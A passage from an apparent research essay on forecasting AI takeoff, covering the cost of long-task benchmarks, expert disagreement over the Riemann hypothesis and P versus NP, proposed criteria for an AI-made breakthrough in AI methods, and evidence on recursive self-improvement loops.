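Longer tasks are difficult to use because they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates what it would take for METR to add 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. It assumes that two specialists would attempt each task, which comes to 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of tasks that AI can do keeps doubling every four months, the cost of a comparable set would rise eightfold in a year.

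Researchers may therefore know least about AI's abilities when those abilities matter most for a takeoff. An AI about to make breakthroughs in its own design would be working on problems that take experts months or years, and nobody could afford to pay many people to solve such problems just for comparison.

### How far away is the missing idea?

Experts may also be unable to tell how close a particular insight is, judging by their forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. Zador reports that in October 2026, five weeks before the proof was announced, Tao said on a podcast that AI still could not make headway on the problem and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before it appeared, though many of them had probably not updated their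 answers. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05 percent.

Those forecasters were too cautious, but McCarthy's hope of building a fully intelligent machine by 1973 was far too bold. Experts are divided again over P versus NP, which was still unsolved in early December 2026. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, a school can quickly check whether a timetable has any clashes, but finding one without clashes might take an enormous search. Most computer scientists believe that some such problems are hard to solve (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

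Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow have studied this question for decades. In a blog post on November 25, 2026, after a run of AI results in their field, Aaronson wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far away. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow (2026) also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

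The two men have similar training and could read the same results, so a gap in knowledge is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Prediction market estimates were also unstable. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. He thought the market had overreacted, but that the old price had been too low.

Someone who cannot decide between Aaronson and Fortnow can still make a rough forecast by giving their views equal weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Aaronson's view implies a 20 percent chance of a proof each year and Fortnow's implies a 0.5 percent chance. The chance of a proof in the first year is then about 10 percent. If five years pass without one, Fortnow's view should get about 75 percent of the weight, and the chance for the following year falls to about 5 percent. A forecast should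 therefore allow for both an early proof and a very long wait.

The timing of a missing insight in AI should be harder to predict than that of a solution to P versus NP. Mathematicians can state P versus NP exactly and would recognize a correct proof, but nobody has stated exactly what AI lacks, and researchers disagree about whether it lacks anything. People who are sure the insight is decades away have no better evidence than people who are sure it will arrive next year.

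### What would count as a breakthrough by AI

A clear standard would help people recognize a breakthrough by AI in AI methods. It would have to meet three conditions:

1. An AI system proposes the central idea after people have given it only a general goal, such as learning from fewer examples.
2. Models that use the idea can do something that the best existing methods cannot achieve with the same data and computing power.
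3. The advantage holds up in large models, and other groups reproduce it.

None of the cases described so far meets this standard. The Riemann proof and the 9/4 theorem contain new ideas, but those ideas are about mathematics. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents worked on small models and reduced failures that people had already defined and measured. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique, and the results fell far short of one that people had already published. The faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic could come from thousands of small improvements.

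AI might also have made a breakthrough that was kept secret. Companies have good reasons to hide their best methods, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. The lack of a published case is therefore only weak evidence that AI has not made a breakthrough.

Recursive self-improvement over many rounds requires AI to make more than one breakthrough. *What Improves, Who Drives It* separates the agent that does the work from the "improver", the process that proposes changes to the agent, tests them and chooses which to keep. An agent can keep getting better while the improver stays the same. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, and find that most self-improvement loops soon level off. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code,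 relies on tests that people designed.

Researchers could test whether a new version of a system is better at improving AI than the old one by giving both the same model to work on, with the same computing power, and measuring which improves it more. AI could make a single breakthrough without getting better at improving AI, because people could build the idea into the next model themselves. But if several insights are missing, and each is harder to find than the last, a system that never got better at this work would take longer to find each one than the one before.
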